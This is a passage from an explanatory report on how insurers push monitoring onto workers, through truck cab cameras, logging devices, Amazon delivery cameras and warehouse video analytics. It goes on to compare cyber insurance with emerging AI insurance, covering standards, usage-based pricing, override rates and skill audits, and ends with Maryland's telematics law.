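As with private cars, a discount does not necessarily lower the bill from one year to the next. Saeger expects fleets that use cameras well to get better rates than their peers, but does not expect rates to fall while large verdicts continue. A small fleet that already spends nearly 5% of its revenue on premiums may be unable to afford to refuse a camera, even if accepting one does not lower its premiums from last year.

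### Who bears the cost of being watched

The company receives the discount for filming its drivers, and the insurance arrangement does not require it to share the money. If it passed on the whole $1,020, a driver who covered 100,000 miles a year would earn an extra cent a mile, or about $20 a week. That would be a 1.5% raise on the average weekly wage in long-distance trucking, which was about $1,300 in early 2026. In ATRI's 2023 survey, 7.3% of drivers suggested extra pay as a way to make driver-facing cameras more acceptable.

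The survey's roughly 2,100 drivers gave driver-facing cameras an approval rating of 2.2 out of 10, while drivers who used road-facing cameras rated those at 8.19. The two kinds of camera often share a casing, so drivers objected to being filmed rather than to the device itself. Wendt (2023), in *Research*, reports that many drivers sleep in their cabs and feared that the camera would film them off duty. Some described managers discussing footage from their rest time. Women rated the cameras' protection of privacy 24% lower than men did, and some had experienced voyeurism or sexual harassment by the staff who reviewed the video.

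ATRI's *Issues and Opportunities with Driver-Facing Cameras* found that approval was 87% higher where companies used footage for coaching and training. A rating 87% higher than 2.2 would still be only 4.1 out of 10.

The best argument that driver-facing cameras help drivers is that the footage can clear them. Legal and insurance experts told ATRI that such footage, when available, clears the driver in 52% of insurance claims and 49% of lawsuits, and points to fault in another 39% of lawsuits. These figures are the experts' impressions, not counts of cases. According to Woodruff Sawyer, the same research found that road-facing cameras clear drivers in about 63% of cases, so a driver can get much of the protection without being filmed. Being filmed could also hurt him. One driver told ATRI that if a car ran a red light and hit his truck, the road-facing camera would show that his light was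 green, but the driver-facing camera might show him taking a drink. Still, drivers who had been through a lawsuit that used driver-facing footage thought better of the cameras than other drivers did.

The evidence on crashes is mixed. Insurers told ATRI that claims fell by 10 to 45% among customers who installed driver-facing cameras, but those customers may have improved their training or hiring at the same time. The AAA Foundation, a road safety charity, estimated in 2017 that video monitoring in every large US truck could prevent about 63,000 crashes and 293 deaths a year. This assumes that the remaining fleets would respond like those already studied, and applying Jin and Vasserman's 30% to drivers who never volunteered requires the same kind of assumption.

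Heavy Duty Trucking's *Truck Crash Rates Are Down. So Why Do Insurance Costs Keep Rising?* lists the six technologies that ATRI's 2026 study linked to lower liability losses, and none of them is a camera that records the driver. They are systems such as forward collision warning, blind spot detection and automatic emergency braking, which help the driver or the truck react to the road. This correlation does not prove that driver-facing cameras fail, but it does undermine the idea that a company must watch its drivers to cut its losses.

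ATRI has begun a study that could give a better answer. It asked fleets to send, by 24 July 2026, safety figures from before and after they installed in-cab monitoring, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *ATRI Wants Motor Carriers for Driver-Facing Camera Study*. A before-and-after comparison could overstate the cameras' benefit. Crash rates have been falling across the industry, so a fleet's rate might have dropped without the cameras, and companies pleased with their cameras may be more willing to send data.

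Heller and DeLong's objection to penalising night shifts applies even more strongly to company drivers. GEICO's score for plug-in recorders is based on miles, hours, unfamiliar routes and night driving, and in many companies a dispatcher decides all of these. The score affects the company's premium, not the driver's pay, but a manager who sees which drivers lower the score may hold it against them.

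A driver who objects can still look for a company that films only the road. *Dual-Facing Dashcams Gain Traction in 2025 Safety Survey* (Lockridge, 2025) reports that 35% of 129 responding fleets used cameras facing both ways, up from 25% or fewer in earlier years. ATRI found that road-facing cameras were much more common. Their average deployment rose from 70% in 2021 to 87% in 2024, while 5% of its fleets cut back on driver-facing ones. So drivers would struggle to avoid every camera but can often avoid being filmed. Their bargaining position has weakened, though, because long-distance trucking employed fewer people in the first half of 2026 than in 2024 and companies had less need to compete for drivers.

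### The logging device that the law requires

Legislation brought electronic logging devices into trucks. US rules limit how long truckers may drive before they rest, and drivers used to record their hours in paper logs, which were easy to falsify. Since December 2017, a federal rule has required most drivers to use a device connected to the engine.

*Unintended Responses to IT-Enabled Monitoring* (2021), by Alex Scott, Andrew Balthrop and Jason Miller, examines the rule's effects. Many large carriers had already adopted the devices, so the rule mainly affected small ones, and the researchers could compare the two groups. Violations of the driving limits fell, especially among small carriers, but crashes did not. Inspectors caught drivers for small carriers more often for unsafe driving such as speeding. The researchers attribute this to drivers rushing to make up for the hours they could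 no longer hide.

The device did what it was designed to do but did not make the roads measurably safer. An AI camera monitors more than driving hours, so it would detect a driver speeding to make up time. But drivers would still be under pressure to deliver, and might respond in some other way that the camera misses.

A public agency wrote the logging rule, so everyone in the industry knew what it required, and researchers could test it with public inspection records. A camera clause in a private policy is not public in this way, and there are no public records to test it with. However, an insurer can drop an ineffective requirement much faster than a government can repeal one, as Cover Whale did when it stopped requiring driver-facing cameras.

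The mandate also made private monitoring cheaper. Once the law had put a recorder in nearly every long-distance truck, an insurer needed only permission to connect to it. GEICO can link to more than 150 brands of recorder and collect hours, location, safety events and information about the driver. Overdrive's *Trucking's State of Surveillance* describes why the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, objected to possible changes to the federal rule. The association feared that devices recording more data more often would let employers learn more about their staff under cover of a government mandate.

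### When the customer wants the camera

A trucking company's customers, the businesses whose goods it carries, can also require these terms. A customer that provides most of the company's work can ask for nearly anything.

Amazon Relay's *How in-cab safety tech can improve trucking operations* describes free dashcams for eligible independent trucking companies and a bonus for each mile driven without a collision. The rate starts at 2 cents and rises to 5 cents after 300,000 miles, so a company that drives 400,000 miles earns $14,500. A serious enough collision returns the company to the start of the scale. Amazon receives collision alerts but combines the data for all of a company's drivers, so the scheme does not give it a score for each person. Amazon pays the bonus to the company, which can decide whether to share it with its drivers.

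Amazon has more control over its delivery vans. It hires small companies, called delivery service partners, which employ the drivers. In February 2021 Amazon confirmed plans to put AI cameras made by Netradyne in these vans. The cameras film the driver, the road and both sides of the van, and give spoken warnings about behaviour such as speeding or looking away. The following month Vice reported that drivers had to sign a form agreeing to the collection of biometric data, such as images of their faces, or lose their jobs. State law determines whether such consent is valid.

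This is a clear example of a flow-down. Amazon chose the camera and wrote the condition, and the delivery company had to impose it on drivers to keep its contract. Drivers had nobody to negotiate with, because their employer could not change the term and Amazon did not employ them. They could look for work elsewhere, but they would face the same condition at Amazon's other delivery partners.

Amazon said that in a 2020 trial covering more than two million miles, accidents fell by 48%. Chance could explain part of the drop over so short a distance. If the vans normally had ten accidents per million miles, the trial would have had about ten instead of 20. In September 2021 Vice reported drivers' complaints that the cameras had marked them down when another car cut in front of them or when they checked a side mirror. The scores could affect both the drivers' bonuses and their employer's, so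 the employer had little reason to side with a driver unless it could get the mark removed.

Freight brokers, who match loads with trucking companies, now have their own reason to ask carriers about safety. In *Montgomery v. Caribe*, decided in May 2026, the US Supreme Court unanimously allowed people to sue brokers under state law for negligently hiring an unsafe carrier. Heavy Duty Trucking's *A Camera Isn't a Safety Program* (2026), sponsored by the camera maker Lytx, tells carriers that brokers want written policies, regular training and incident reports as well as footage. Lytx has an interest in making carriers anxious, but a broker facing lawsuits will plainly want evidence to show a jury. A carrier could then face the same demand from both its insurer and its brokers.

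### Cameras in warehouses and factories

The same chain can reach people who never drive. Nearly every US state requires employers to buy workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work whoever caused them. Insurers calculate the premium from the payroll, a rate for the type of work and a multiplier based on the employer's past claims. Suppose a warehouse has a payroll of $5 million and a rate of $4 per $100, giving a base premium of $200,000. It would pay $250,000 with a multiplier of 1.25 and $170,000 with a multiplier of 0.85. Fewer injuries could therefore save it $80,000 a year, which it could spend on monitoring software.

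Some insurance providers now supply the monitoring software. CompScience sells workers' compensation cover together with a system that analyses video from a workplace's existing security cameras to find hazards, such as people walking close to forklifts. The employer may not need to install anything, and workers may not notice that the security cameras are now used to assess how they lift boxes.

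Workers have more to gain from this monitoring than truck drivers do, since the injuries it prevents are their own. But workers' compensation does not depend on fault, so footage cannot clear a worker as it can clear a driver, and an insurer could use it to argue that an injury did not happen at work. Workers who expect this may hesitate to claim.

An employer can reduce this risk and keep the safety benefit. If forklifts keep nearly hitting people at one corner, a system that blurs faces and reports hazards by location would give the manager enough reason to move a shelf. The employer needs scores for individual workers only to coach, reward or discipline them.

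### What drivers and unions have bargained for

In ATRI's 2023 survey, drivers' most popular suggestion for limiting the cameras, from 18.8%, was that companies should view driver-facing footage only after a crash. Another 16.7% wanted the camera off whenever the truck was not moving, and many asked for a shutter they could close by hand. Some proposed legally binding contracts or outside auditors, because a company can change an ordinary policy at any time. About 6% thought cameras were suitable only for new drivers and those with safety violations. Legal experts told ATRI that switching a camera off for some drivers would expose the company to lawsuits, so the threat of jury awards, which led companies to install the cameras, also makes it harder for them to turn the cameras off.

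A union can put such limits into an enforceable contract. The Teamsters, who represent drivers at the parcel company UPS, have long had a clause that generally stops the company from dismissing someone based solely on tracking data, except in cases of dishonesty. Their 2023 agreement also restricts driver-facing cameras. The dismissal clause lets UPS keep tracking drivers but limits how it can use the data, and many drivers care more about the consequences than about being recorded.

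Such an agreement works best when the employer controls the decision. A large company that pays most of its own claims does not have to follow an insurer's conditions, but a fleet of ten trucks that promised its drivers no cameras might lose its cover. ATRI found that fleets that kept more of the risk in their primary cover had lower combined losses and premiums, whatever their size, so some companies may be able to gain more freedom from insurers' conditions by keeping more risk. This is risky for a small company, because a single bad crash could bankrupt it.

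Bargaining is harder still when the employer's customer sets the terms. In April 2023, 84 drivers at an Amazon delivery contractor in Palmdale, California, joined the Teamsters, and the contractor recognised the union and agreed a contract. Amazon ended its agreement with the contractor and said it had made that decision before the drivers organised, because of poor performance. The union has argued that Amazon is also the drivers' employer and must bargain with them. If that argument fails, drivers can bargain over cameras only with a contractor that has no power to limit their use.

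## Insurers as regulators, from cyber insurance to AI insurance

Insurers that ask for dashcams and black boxes say the devices prevent crashes. If they do, these insurers are doing some of the work of a safety regulator. Legal scholars use the term "regulation by insurance" for the claim that insurers reduce harm by setting, pricing and checking standards of conduct. Insurers have tried this with computer security for more than twenty years and are starting to try it with AI.

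Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers could outperform governments in some areas because they are better at collecting the information that safety rules depend on. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they point out that agencies often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate. An agency can also keep using inaccurate data because it does not pay for the accidents, whereas an insurer with inaccurate data loses money. Once a customer has paid the premium, the insurer keeps the savings from every accident it prevents.

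One of their examples is Lojack, a transmitter that helps owners recover stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so each device protects other people's cars too. The owner pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so too few people buy one. An insurer that covers many cars gains from the wider deterrence, and insurers often took 20% off the premium for owners who fitted one.

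Ben-Shahar and Logue also contrast government mandates with the menu of options an insurer can offer. A mandate makes everyone install sprinklers, while an insurer can charge more for a house without them and let the owner decide. This is a good argument for discounts but a much weaker one for underwriting conditions, because a trucker whose insurer will not cover him without a camera does not get that choice.

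### The sceptics' baseline

In 2022 the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied that most of what insurers do about safety only offsets a problem that insurance creates. People are less careful once they are insured, and insurers then use inspections, coaching and deductibles to restore some of that care.

Suppose a group of firms would have 100 accidents a year without insurance. Once insured, they take less care and have 130. Their insurers start inspecting them, and the number falls to 115. The insurers can truthfully say that inspections prevented 15 accidents, but the firms still have 15 more than they would have had without insurance.

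Jin and Vasserman's 30% figure has the same limit, because they compared insured drivers with a monitoring device to the same drivers without one. This hardly matters for car insurance, since nearly every driver must have cover and the practical choice is between monitored and unmonitored cover. Companies can usually decide whether to buy cyber or AI insurance, so for them the sceptics' comparison with no insurance is a fair test.

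In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) defends a qualified version of the claim. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that insures AI. AIUC would profit if governments relied on insurers, though it did not fund the research. Trout nevertheless discusses the sceptics' evidence at length. An insurer that teaches a client to be safer may lose that client to a rival, which can offer a lower price because it has not paid for the teaching. According to one study that Trout cites, insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have mostly coached them on avoiding lawsuits, and much less on treating staff fairly.

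That last failure is possible because liability insurance pays for successful lawsuits, and a company can reduce those without reducing harm, for example by destroying records of its own carelessness. Trout calls this the worst way for regulation by insurance to go wrong. He thinks strict liability would help, because victims who don't have to prove carelessness lose less when the records disappear.

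### When insurers could reduce harm, and when they do

The first step in Trout's two-step framework is to ask whether something was already making people too careless. If firms took the right amount of care without insurance, insurance could only make them take less.

The classic example of such a distortion is a firm that could not pay for the harm it might cause, which lawyers call judgment-proof. Consider a haulage firm with assets of $1 million and a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million crash. The expected harm is $100,000 a year, but the firm can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $10,000. A braking system that costs $20,000 a year and halves the risk would prevent $50,000 of expected harm but save the uninsured firm only $5,000, so the firm does not buy it.

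If the law requires the firm to insure the full $10 million and the insurer charges the expected cost, the premium is $100,000 without the braking system and $50,000 with it, so the firm buys the system. This works only if the insurer knows about the system. If the insurer charges every firm of that size $100,000, the system doesn't lower the premium, and the firm has even less reason to buy it than when it was uninsured.

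Trout lists other distortions that insurers might correct. Firms may expect the government to rescue them, cut corners in a race against competitors, or neglect safety research because rivals would copy it. People are also overconfident about rare disasters. Trout expects insurers to add the most where rare catastrophes harm third parties, and little where customers can see that a product is unsafe and stop buying it.

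The second step is to ask whether insurers will make the effort. The table sets out Trout's main findings.

| | Insurers tend to do more | Insurers tend to do less |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Large companies, whose premiums justify individual attention | Consumers and small businesses |
| Risk | Very large losses that the insurer knowingly covers | Harm that appears decades later, or criminals who change tactics |
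| Insurer | Specialists, and mutuals (insurers owned by their customers) | Generalists, and a company's own in-house insurer |
| Market | Few insurers, so that each keeps the gains from its safety work | Many rivals, who can poach customers once they are safer |

The studies of pollution insurance that Trout cites fit this pattern. Cover for minor, frequent pollution was sometimes associated with more pollution, while cover for disasters such as leaking storage tanks seems to have made firms more careful.

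Automated monitoring lets insurers supervise people who used to cost too much to supervise. By the criteria above, private car insurance should be poorly suited to regulation by insurers, because it consists of millions of small policies sold by competing companies. No insurer would pay an inspector to ride with one ordinary driver, but the insurer that Jin and Vasserman studied could track a driver for about $35.

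Trout wants the law to require a few leading AI developers to buy at least $2 billion of catastrophe insurance, ideally from a mutual they own together. The insurer would monitor these developers, not the people who use their products.

### How cyber insurers came to set security rules

Cyber insurance pays for data breaches, ransomware and similar incidents. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces it to a 2002 California law that made companies report breaches of personal data. Once people learned that thieves had their data, they sued, and companies wanted insurance against the lawsuits. A 2015 study by the Ponemon Institute put the average legal cost of a breach at $1.07 million and the cost of notifying people at $170,000.

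Cyber insurers set terms for their customers' conduct from the start. *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* quotes a sample policy from 2003 in which the customer promised to keep its computer systems at the standard described in its application. Insurers also refused to cover losses caused by a customer's failure to back up its files.

The US government hoped cyber insurance would do much more. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to make the market grow. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, the idea was that insurers would learn from claims which safeguards worked, demand those safeguards and reward companies that used them. Insurers could revise their terms every year, while a government might take many years to pass one regulation.

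Then claims for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, jumped in 2019 and 2020. Insurers had not expected it, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Some safeguards have since become common conditions of cover. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports a consensus among insurers on requiring two of them:

- Multi-factor login makes a user prove her identity in a second way, for example with a code on her phone, so that a stolen password is not enough.
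- Endpoint detection is software on laptops, phones and servers that records activity, such as which programs run, and alerts security staff to signs of an intruder.

Schwarcz and Wolff say, more cautiously, that insurers sometimes require specific controls such as multi-factor login. Tech Policy Press credits insurers' worries in the 2010s with making multi-factor login an industry mainstay. How much credit insurers deserve is unclear, because companies hit by ransomware had their own reasons to improve security.

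Insurers also used to check customers' security with an annual questionnaire. A company could honestly answer that it used multi-factor login while forgetting a few old accounts that lacked it. Now some insurers continuously scan customers' systems from outside for weaknesses, and some get data from the cloud companies that host those systems.

Ben-Shahar and Logue explain that insurers save money by trusting most applications and closely checking only those of customers who later claim. If an insurer finds that it relied on a serious falsehood in the questionnaire, it can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. A company that forgot its old accounts may therefore discover the mistake when an intruder uses one of them, much as a driver may discover after a crash that her black box had stopped recording.

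These conditions reach employees the same way camera requirements reach truck drivers. The insurer asks the company to use endpoint software, and the company installs it on every work laptop. The software looks for intruders and usually does not give the insurer a score for each employee. But a log of the programs that ran on a laptop also shows what its user was doing, and the employer can use it for other purposes.

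An office worker who objects to endpoint software has few other places to work if most large employers buy cyber insurance on similar terms. The software is much less intrusive than a camera in a truck's cab, but it may be harder to avoid, since many fleets film only the road. Whether it matters to the worker depends mostly on what her employer does with the logs, which an insurer's security condition does not necessarily cover.

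### Whether the conditions reduced losses

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses insurers' own accounts to compare the loss ratios of the 20 largest US cyber insurers. A loss ratio is the share of premiums that an insurer spends on claims, here including some legal costs. The gap between the best and worst quarter of insurers grew from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, during the ransomware surge. The report takes this as a sign that careful underwriting and safety advice led to fewer and smaller claims.

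The gap in loss ratios between insurers is weak evidence that insurance made anyone safer. If two insurers have identical customers and each has $50 million in claims, but one collects $100 million in premiums and the other $200 million, their loss ratios are 50% and 25%. An insurer can also lower its ratio by turning away badly protected companies, whose losses from hacks then fall on someone else. Trout and colleagues plausibly argue that accurate pricing alone cannot explain such a wide gap, but the other causes they list include the choice of customers, which shifts losses without preventing them.

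They also cite a survey of German businesses, in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years at insured firms and by 250% across the economy. The large gap is consistent with insurance making firms safer. But if insurers stopped accepting firms without multi-factor login during those years, the insured group would have become safer even if no firm had changed its habits.

A model in *Cyber Insurance and Risk Management* (Hui, Hui and Yue, 2019) suggests that cyber insurance may lead firms to do less to prevent attacks and more to limit the damage afterwards. In the model, insured firms accept less risk when the policy covers fewer kinds of event but pays more for each.

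Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that cyber insurers have done little to strengthen security. They say most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and sector, so a company that spends more on security pays about the same premium as before. Trout and colleagues, however, report that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% to companies with excellent security. Both can be true, because the discounts may be too small to matter. A company that pays $40,000 a year in premiums would save at most $10,000, which is not enough to hire a security specialist.

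Trout replies that even crude premiums do some good, because a company pays more as it grows and takes on more risk. Trout also argues that insurers must be setting premiums about right on average, since cyber insurance is profitable. The point about growth is fair, but an insurer can profit even if the number of attacks stays constant or rises, as long as its premiums keep up.

Coverage conditions may have improved companies' security where premiums could not. An insurer that cannot measure a company's security well enough to price it can still refuse to cover anyone without multi-factor login. If that is how these conditions arose, poor measurement makes compulsory terms more likely. An insurer that measures risk well can offer a choice of terms at different prices, as Ben-Shahar and Logue hoped, while one that measures it badly has to require the same precautions of everyone.

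Insurers can also make it harder to learn which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, write that the lawyers whom insurers provide after an attack sometimes do not want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, because the victims' lawyers might obtain the report. Insurers then lack the data they need to decide which conditions to impose. Trout accepts this criticism and thinks only public rules can fix the problem, such as laws that require companies to disclose incidents. Erkan (2023), in *The Current State of Cyber Insurance and Regulation*, reviewed the literature and also concluded that the market still needed regulation.

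### What cyber insurance suggests about AI

In August 2025 Schwarcz, the co-author of the 2022 critique, and Josephine Wolff, a scholar of cybersecurity policy, published a paper applying these lessons to AI. They expect insurers to help AI companies limit their liability without making many of their systems much safer. Schwarcz and Wolff give four reasons:

- Companies rarely have to report harm caused by AI, so insurers have little data. If a criminal uses AI to write malicious code, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.
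- Few insurers employ people who can assess an AI system, and brokers and customers press for quick, unintrusive checks.
- Experts do not agree on which safeguards work, beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.
- Most companies rely on a handful of AI models, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once.

They make an exception for self-driving cars. Crashes are frequent and hard to hide, so insurers may be able to predict them well. Usage-based car insurance had the same advantage, which is a reason to doubt that its success at predicting claims will carry over to software that gives bad advice or moves money to the wrong account.

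Trout objects that insurers do not have to wait for accidents, because they can cheaply test a live AI system by attacking it (red-teaming). Nobody could test a nuclear power station that way, yet Trout says that in the 1970s insurers put the chance of a serious nuclear incident at about one in 400 for each year a reactor ran. That proved roughly right, while the latest government report at the time had put it at one in 20,000.

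The nuclear example shows that insurers can sometimes price a danger with very little data. But Trout also studied cases where they failed badly, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures during the Covid pandemic, which they did not foresee. Trout argues that insurers do fairly well with dangers they have already identified and badly with ones nobody has thought of, and adds that governments did no better. AI could produce both familiar dangers and ones nobody has thought of.

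Schwarcz and Wolff therefore want governments to start early with rules on reporting, audits and tests. Trout also wants better reporting, along with clearer liability, so the two sides disagree more about how much insurers can add than about what governments should do.

### Exclusions, new policies and AIUC-1

Much AI insurance today is unintentional. A company's general, cyber or professional policy may cover losses that AI causes because nobody thought to mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues report that as of March 2026 it accounted for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and act with little human supervision.

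Insurers have begun to remove AI coverage from business policies. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording in the United States, filed optional clauses that took effect in January 2026. They let an insurer exclude generative AI from general liability policies, which cover businesses that injure other people or damage other people's property. The clauses define generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data that can create content such as text, images or code. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance also filed exclusions, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

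An AI exclusion may lead to monitoring even though it sets no rules for staff. If an employee uses a chatbot to write an advertisement and the company is sued over it, an insurer with such a clause may refuse to pay. The company then has a reason to find out who uses AI at work and for what. This is a guess about how employers will react, since the exclusions are too new to provide evidence. An employer could just as well buy AI cover instead.

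Some insurers now offer that cover by adding AI clauses to cyber policies, often with a low payout limit. Others sell separate policies, with limits of up to $50 million, for losses from invented facts, leaked data, copyright claims or damage to a company's reputation. Trout and colleagues describe these products as expensive, scarce and often narrow, and say the largest companies would need 10 to 100 times as much cover.

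To decide whom to cover, insurers can look at whether a company's AI meets a recognised standard. AIUC, Trout's employer, published one called AIUC-1 in 2025, aimed mainly at AI agents that businesses use. Trout and colleagues compare it with three others:

| | ISO 42001 | NIST's AI framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher | International standards body | US government agency | Cloud Security Alliance | AIUC |
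| First published | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Updated | Every few years | Every few years | Unknown | Every three months |
| Offers certification | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sets scores the AI must reach | No | No | No | Yes |

The comparison favors AIUC-1, but the co-authors who reviewed it took no position on the standard's relative merits. AIUC-1's distinctive feature is still useful for insurance, because a system that passed a test may behave differently after a later update.

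AIUC-1 tests the AI, and nothing in the comparison scores the people who work with it. AI insurance differs in this way from the insurance behind black boxes and cab cameras. The more an insurer learns by testing the software directly, the less it needs to know about individual employees, but only while the software does the work alone. When a person is supposed to check its output, the risk depends on how well they check it.

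### Proposals to track staff and their use of AI

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, is mostly a plan. Its authors come from insurers such as QBE and Generali, universities, and the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, and only Trout necessarily endorses all of it. They think AI insurance policies with limits in the billions are possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards and wording.

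They also suggest that underwriters ask who manages AI risk at a company, what authority and track record those people have, and whether they can explain the main safeguards. A thorough underwriter would look at how staff supervise the AI as well, ideally including override rates (how often a person rejects what the AI proposes).

An override rate measures a worker's behaviour and is easy to misread. If an AI system drafts 200 decisions a day and 5% of them are wrong, a reviewer who overrides 2 a day misses at least 8 of the 10 errors. A reviewer who overrides 20 may catch all 10, but would then also reject 10 good decisions. Neither rate is good or bad in itself, and the right rate changes whenever the AI improves. Reviewers would learn to reject sound decisions if an insurer rewarded high rates, and to stop checking if it rewarded low ones.

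The paper also argues that insurers should price AI cover by use, and compares this to commercial vehicle telematics. Its formula multiplies the average cost of an incident, the chance of one per unit of use, and the amount of use. It then adjusts for the system's safeguards, the industry and the risk that one failure hits many customers at once, and allows for profit.

Suppose that an incident costs $20,000 on average and happens once in 100,000 tasks, and that a bank's AI agents perform a million tasks a year. The expected loss is $200,000. Good safeguards reduce this by 10%, working in the financial sector adds 50%, and the risk of a shared failure adds 20%, bringing it to $324,000. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $360,000. An otherwise identical user whose agents perform 100,000 tasks a year would pay $36,000.

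An insurer that cannot see usage might charge both the average, $198,000. The light user would share its data to save $162,000. Trout and colleagues present this as an advantage, because light users stop subsidising heavy ones and can afford cover. The same incentive could also start unravelling among the companies that buy AI cover.

The companies would not have to install anything. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to form partnerships with cloud companies and with the firms that provide AI models, which already hold the data. The insurer might then learn:

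- how much a customer uses a model, and which version
- whether the customer has switched off the provider's content filter, and how often the provider blocks its requests
- which tools its AI agents use, and how often they take important actions such as moving money
- whether the points at which a human should approve an action are working as intended.

These figures describe a company, but a manager can still trace them to a person, and quickly in a small firm where only two people use the AI. If an insurer raised the premium because the provider had blocked 300 requests, the manager would want to know who had typed them. Fleet managers have the same reason to look for the driver who lowers the company's score.

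Cyber insurers already obtain security data from cloud companies, so the idea is practical. For AI it remains a recommendation. Trout and colleagues place it in a second stage, after a first stage of frequent, labour-intensive audits. They do not say how long the first stage would last, and cyber insurers took decades to start obtaining such data.

They also propose that insurers encourage or require a detailed technical investigation before settling a large claim. Investigators would need logs to determine whether the AI model, the company's settings or an employee caused the loss. Insurers that exclude faults in the underlying model would need the same logs to tell whether the exclusion applied. To be sure of its cover, a company would have to keep these logs from the start for every employee who works with the system.

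### A model of insurers auditing human skill

*Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) starts from the opposite worry, that people will lose the ability to check AI. An AI-written translation or radiology report can read as well as an expert's, so a client cannot tell whether anyone at the firm would notice a mistake. The skill of noticing mistakes fades without practice. Bauer cites research in which experienced endoscopists became worse at finding precancerous growths after routinely working with AI.

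In Bauer's model, a firm can demonstrate this skill by promising to pay a large sum whenever an AI error gets past its staff. The promise costs less for a firm whose people still catch errors than for one that only pretends. Clients believe the promise only up to the amount they could collect, so the firm buys insurance to back a bigger one. The insurer can check whether the skill is real by auditing training logs, staff rosters and drills in which people handle AI errors.

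An example with invented figures shows why the audit matters. Two firms each promise €5 million per job, of which the firm would pay €1 million and its insurer €4 million. In 2% of jobs, the AI makes an error that the client could prove. The skilled firm misses 20% of those errors and the pretender 50%. The insurer charges its expected claims plus 20%.

| | Skilled firm's cost per job | Pretender's cost per job | Difference |
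|---|---|---|---|
| The part each firm pays itself | €4,000 | €10,000 | €6,000 |
| Insurance premium after a perfect audit | €19,200 | €48,000 | €28,800 |
| Total after a perfect audit | €23,200 | €58,000 | €34,800 |

Without an audit, the insurer charges both firms the same premium, so the promise costs the pretender only €6,000 more than it costs the skilled firm. A perfect audit raises the difference to €34,800, which makes the promise much harder to fake. If the insurer doubled its share to €8 million without auditing, the difference would remain €6,000. Bauer concludes that larger AI policies will not help clients recognise skilled firms unless insurers also inspect how those firms train and use their people.

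The audit also preserves the firm's incentive to keep its staff in practice. In Bauer's main scenario, where the insurer prices the whole profession together, the skilled firm keeps 49% of the gain from certification if the insurer cannot observe skill and 97% if it observes everything. Without the audit, much of the gain subsidises firms that let the skill fade.

However, more auditing can narrow the range of jobs for which certificates are available. Insurers' findings can reach clients through tenders and brokers' ratings, and a client who already knows which firm is skilled does not need the promise. When clients learn 35% of what the insurer knows, the range is widest at an audit precision of 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they learn 95%, it is widest at about 0.16.

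All of this is theory. Bauer's numbers come from a constructed scenario, and the paper proposes a way to test the model against real data but does not report such a test. The model assumes that an audit reveals how skilled the firm is, but real training logs may show only that people attended. Insurers that relied on attendance would repeat the mistake of the cyber questionnaires.

Such audits could help or harm staff. An employer that must show its insurer regular drills has to give people time to practise, which might preserve a radiologist's skills and her job. But the employer would also have a record of every error she missed in a drill. Bauer's premium formula uses the rate at which the whole firm misses errors, so the insurer could ask for results without names. The employer would still know the names, and the formula doesn't account for how staff feel about being tested.

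## What the law forbids, allows and leaves open

Where a person lives strongly affects whether an insurer or employer can hold them to a monitoring term. In the United States, insurance is regulated largely by the states, and Congress has passed no general law on monitoring at work. The European Union has broad rules on personal data and AI that cover both insurers and employers. Some of these laws stop companies from requiring monitoring, and others stop them from using the data, limit when consent is valid, or regulate the software.

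### Maryland's ban on compulsory tracking

Since October 2020, section 27-501(t) of Maryland's insurance code has forbidden private car insurers to make a tracking programme a condition of cover. The act that added it, the Maryland General Assembly's *Automobile Insurance* (2020), exempts insurers that sell only tracked policies. An exempt insurer must tell people this when they apply, when they renew and in its advertising. The exemption allows some car makers and technology-based insurers to require tracking in Maryland.

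An insurer that sells both tracked and untracked policies must therefore let customers choose, but one that sells only tracked policies need not. The exemption makes sense as long as customers can buy an untracked policy elsewhere. But if every insurer in the state stopped selling untracked policies, none would be breaking this law. The section also puts no limit on the price of an untracked policy, so it does not prevent unravelling.

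The same act weakened a protection for families. A Maryland insurer that wants to raise a household's premium because of one person's driving record must normally offer to continue the policy without covering that person. The act removed this duty for increases based on tracking. In return, the insurer must now explain which part of the tracking score raised the premium and by how much. The customer can protest the increase, and can ask for a hearing if it exceeds 15%.

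Insurers have argued over what counts as a premium increase. In its draft bulletin *Clarification of Requirements for Insurers’ Use of Telematics Programs* (2025), the Maryland Insurance Administration counts the loss of a tracking discount, even an introductory one that has expired. Suppose a customer's premium rises from $900 to $990 because her $60 introductory tracking discount ended and the insurer raised everyone's rates by $30. The notice would have to give both totals and attribute two-thirds of the increase to tracking.

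### The bill that would have closed the exemption

The Maryland General Assembly's Senate Bill 351, *Private Passenger Motor Vehicle Insurance* (2026), would have deleted the exemption, so every insurer of private cars would have had to offer cover without tracking. It would also have barred insurers from using tracking data to cancel a policy or to refuse to sell or renew one. Customers would have gained a way to correct wrong data, and the regulator would have had to limit what insurers collect. Insurers could still have raised premiums for a bad score, but at most once every six months.

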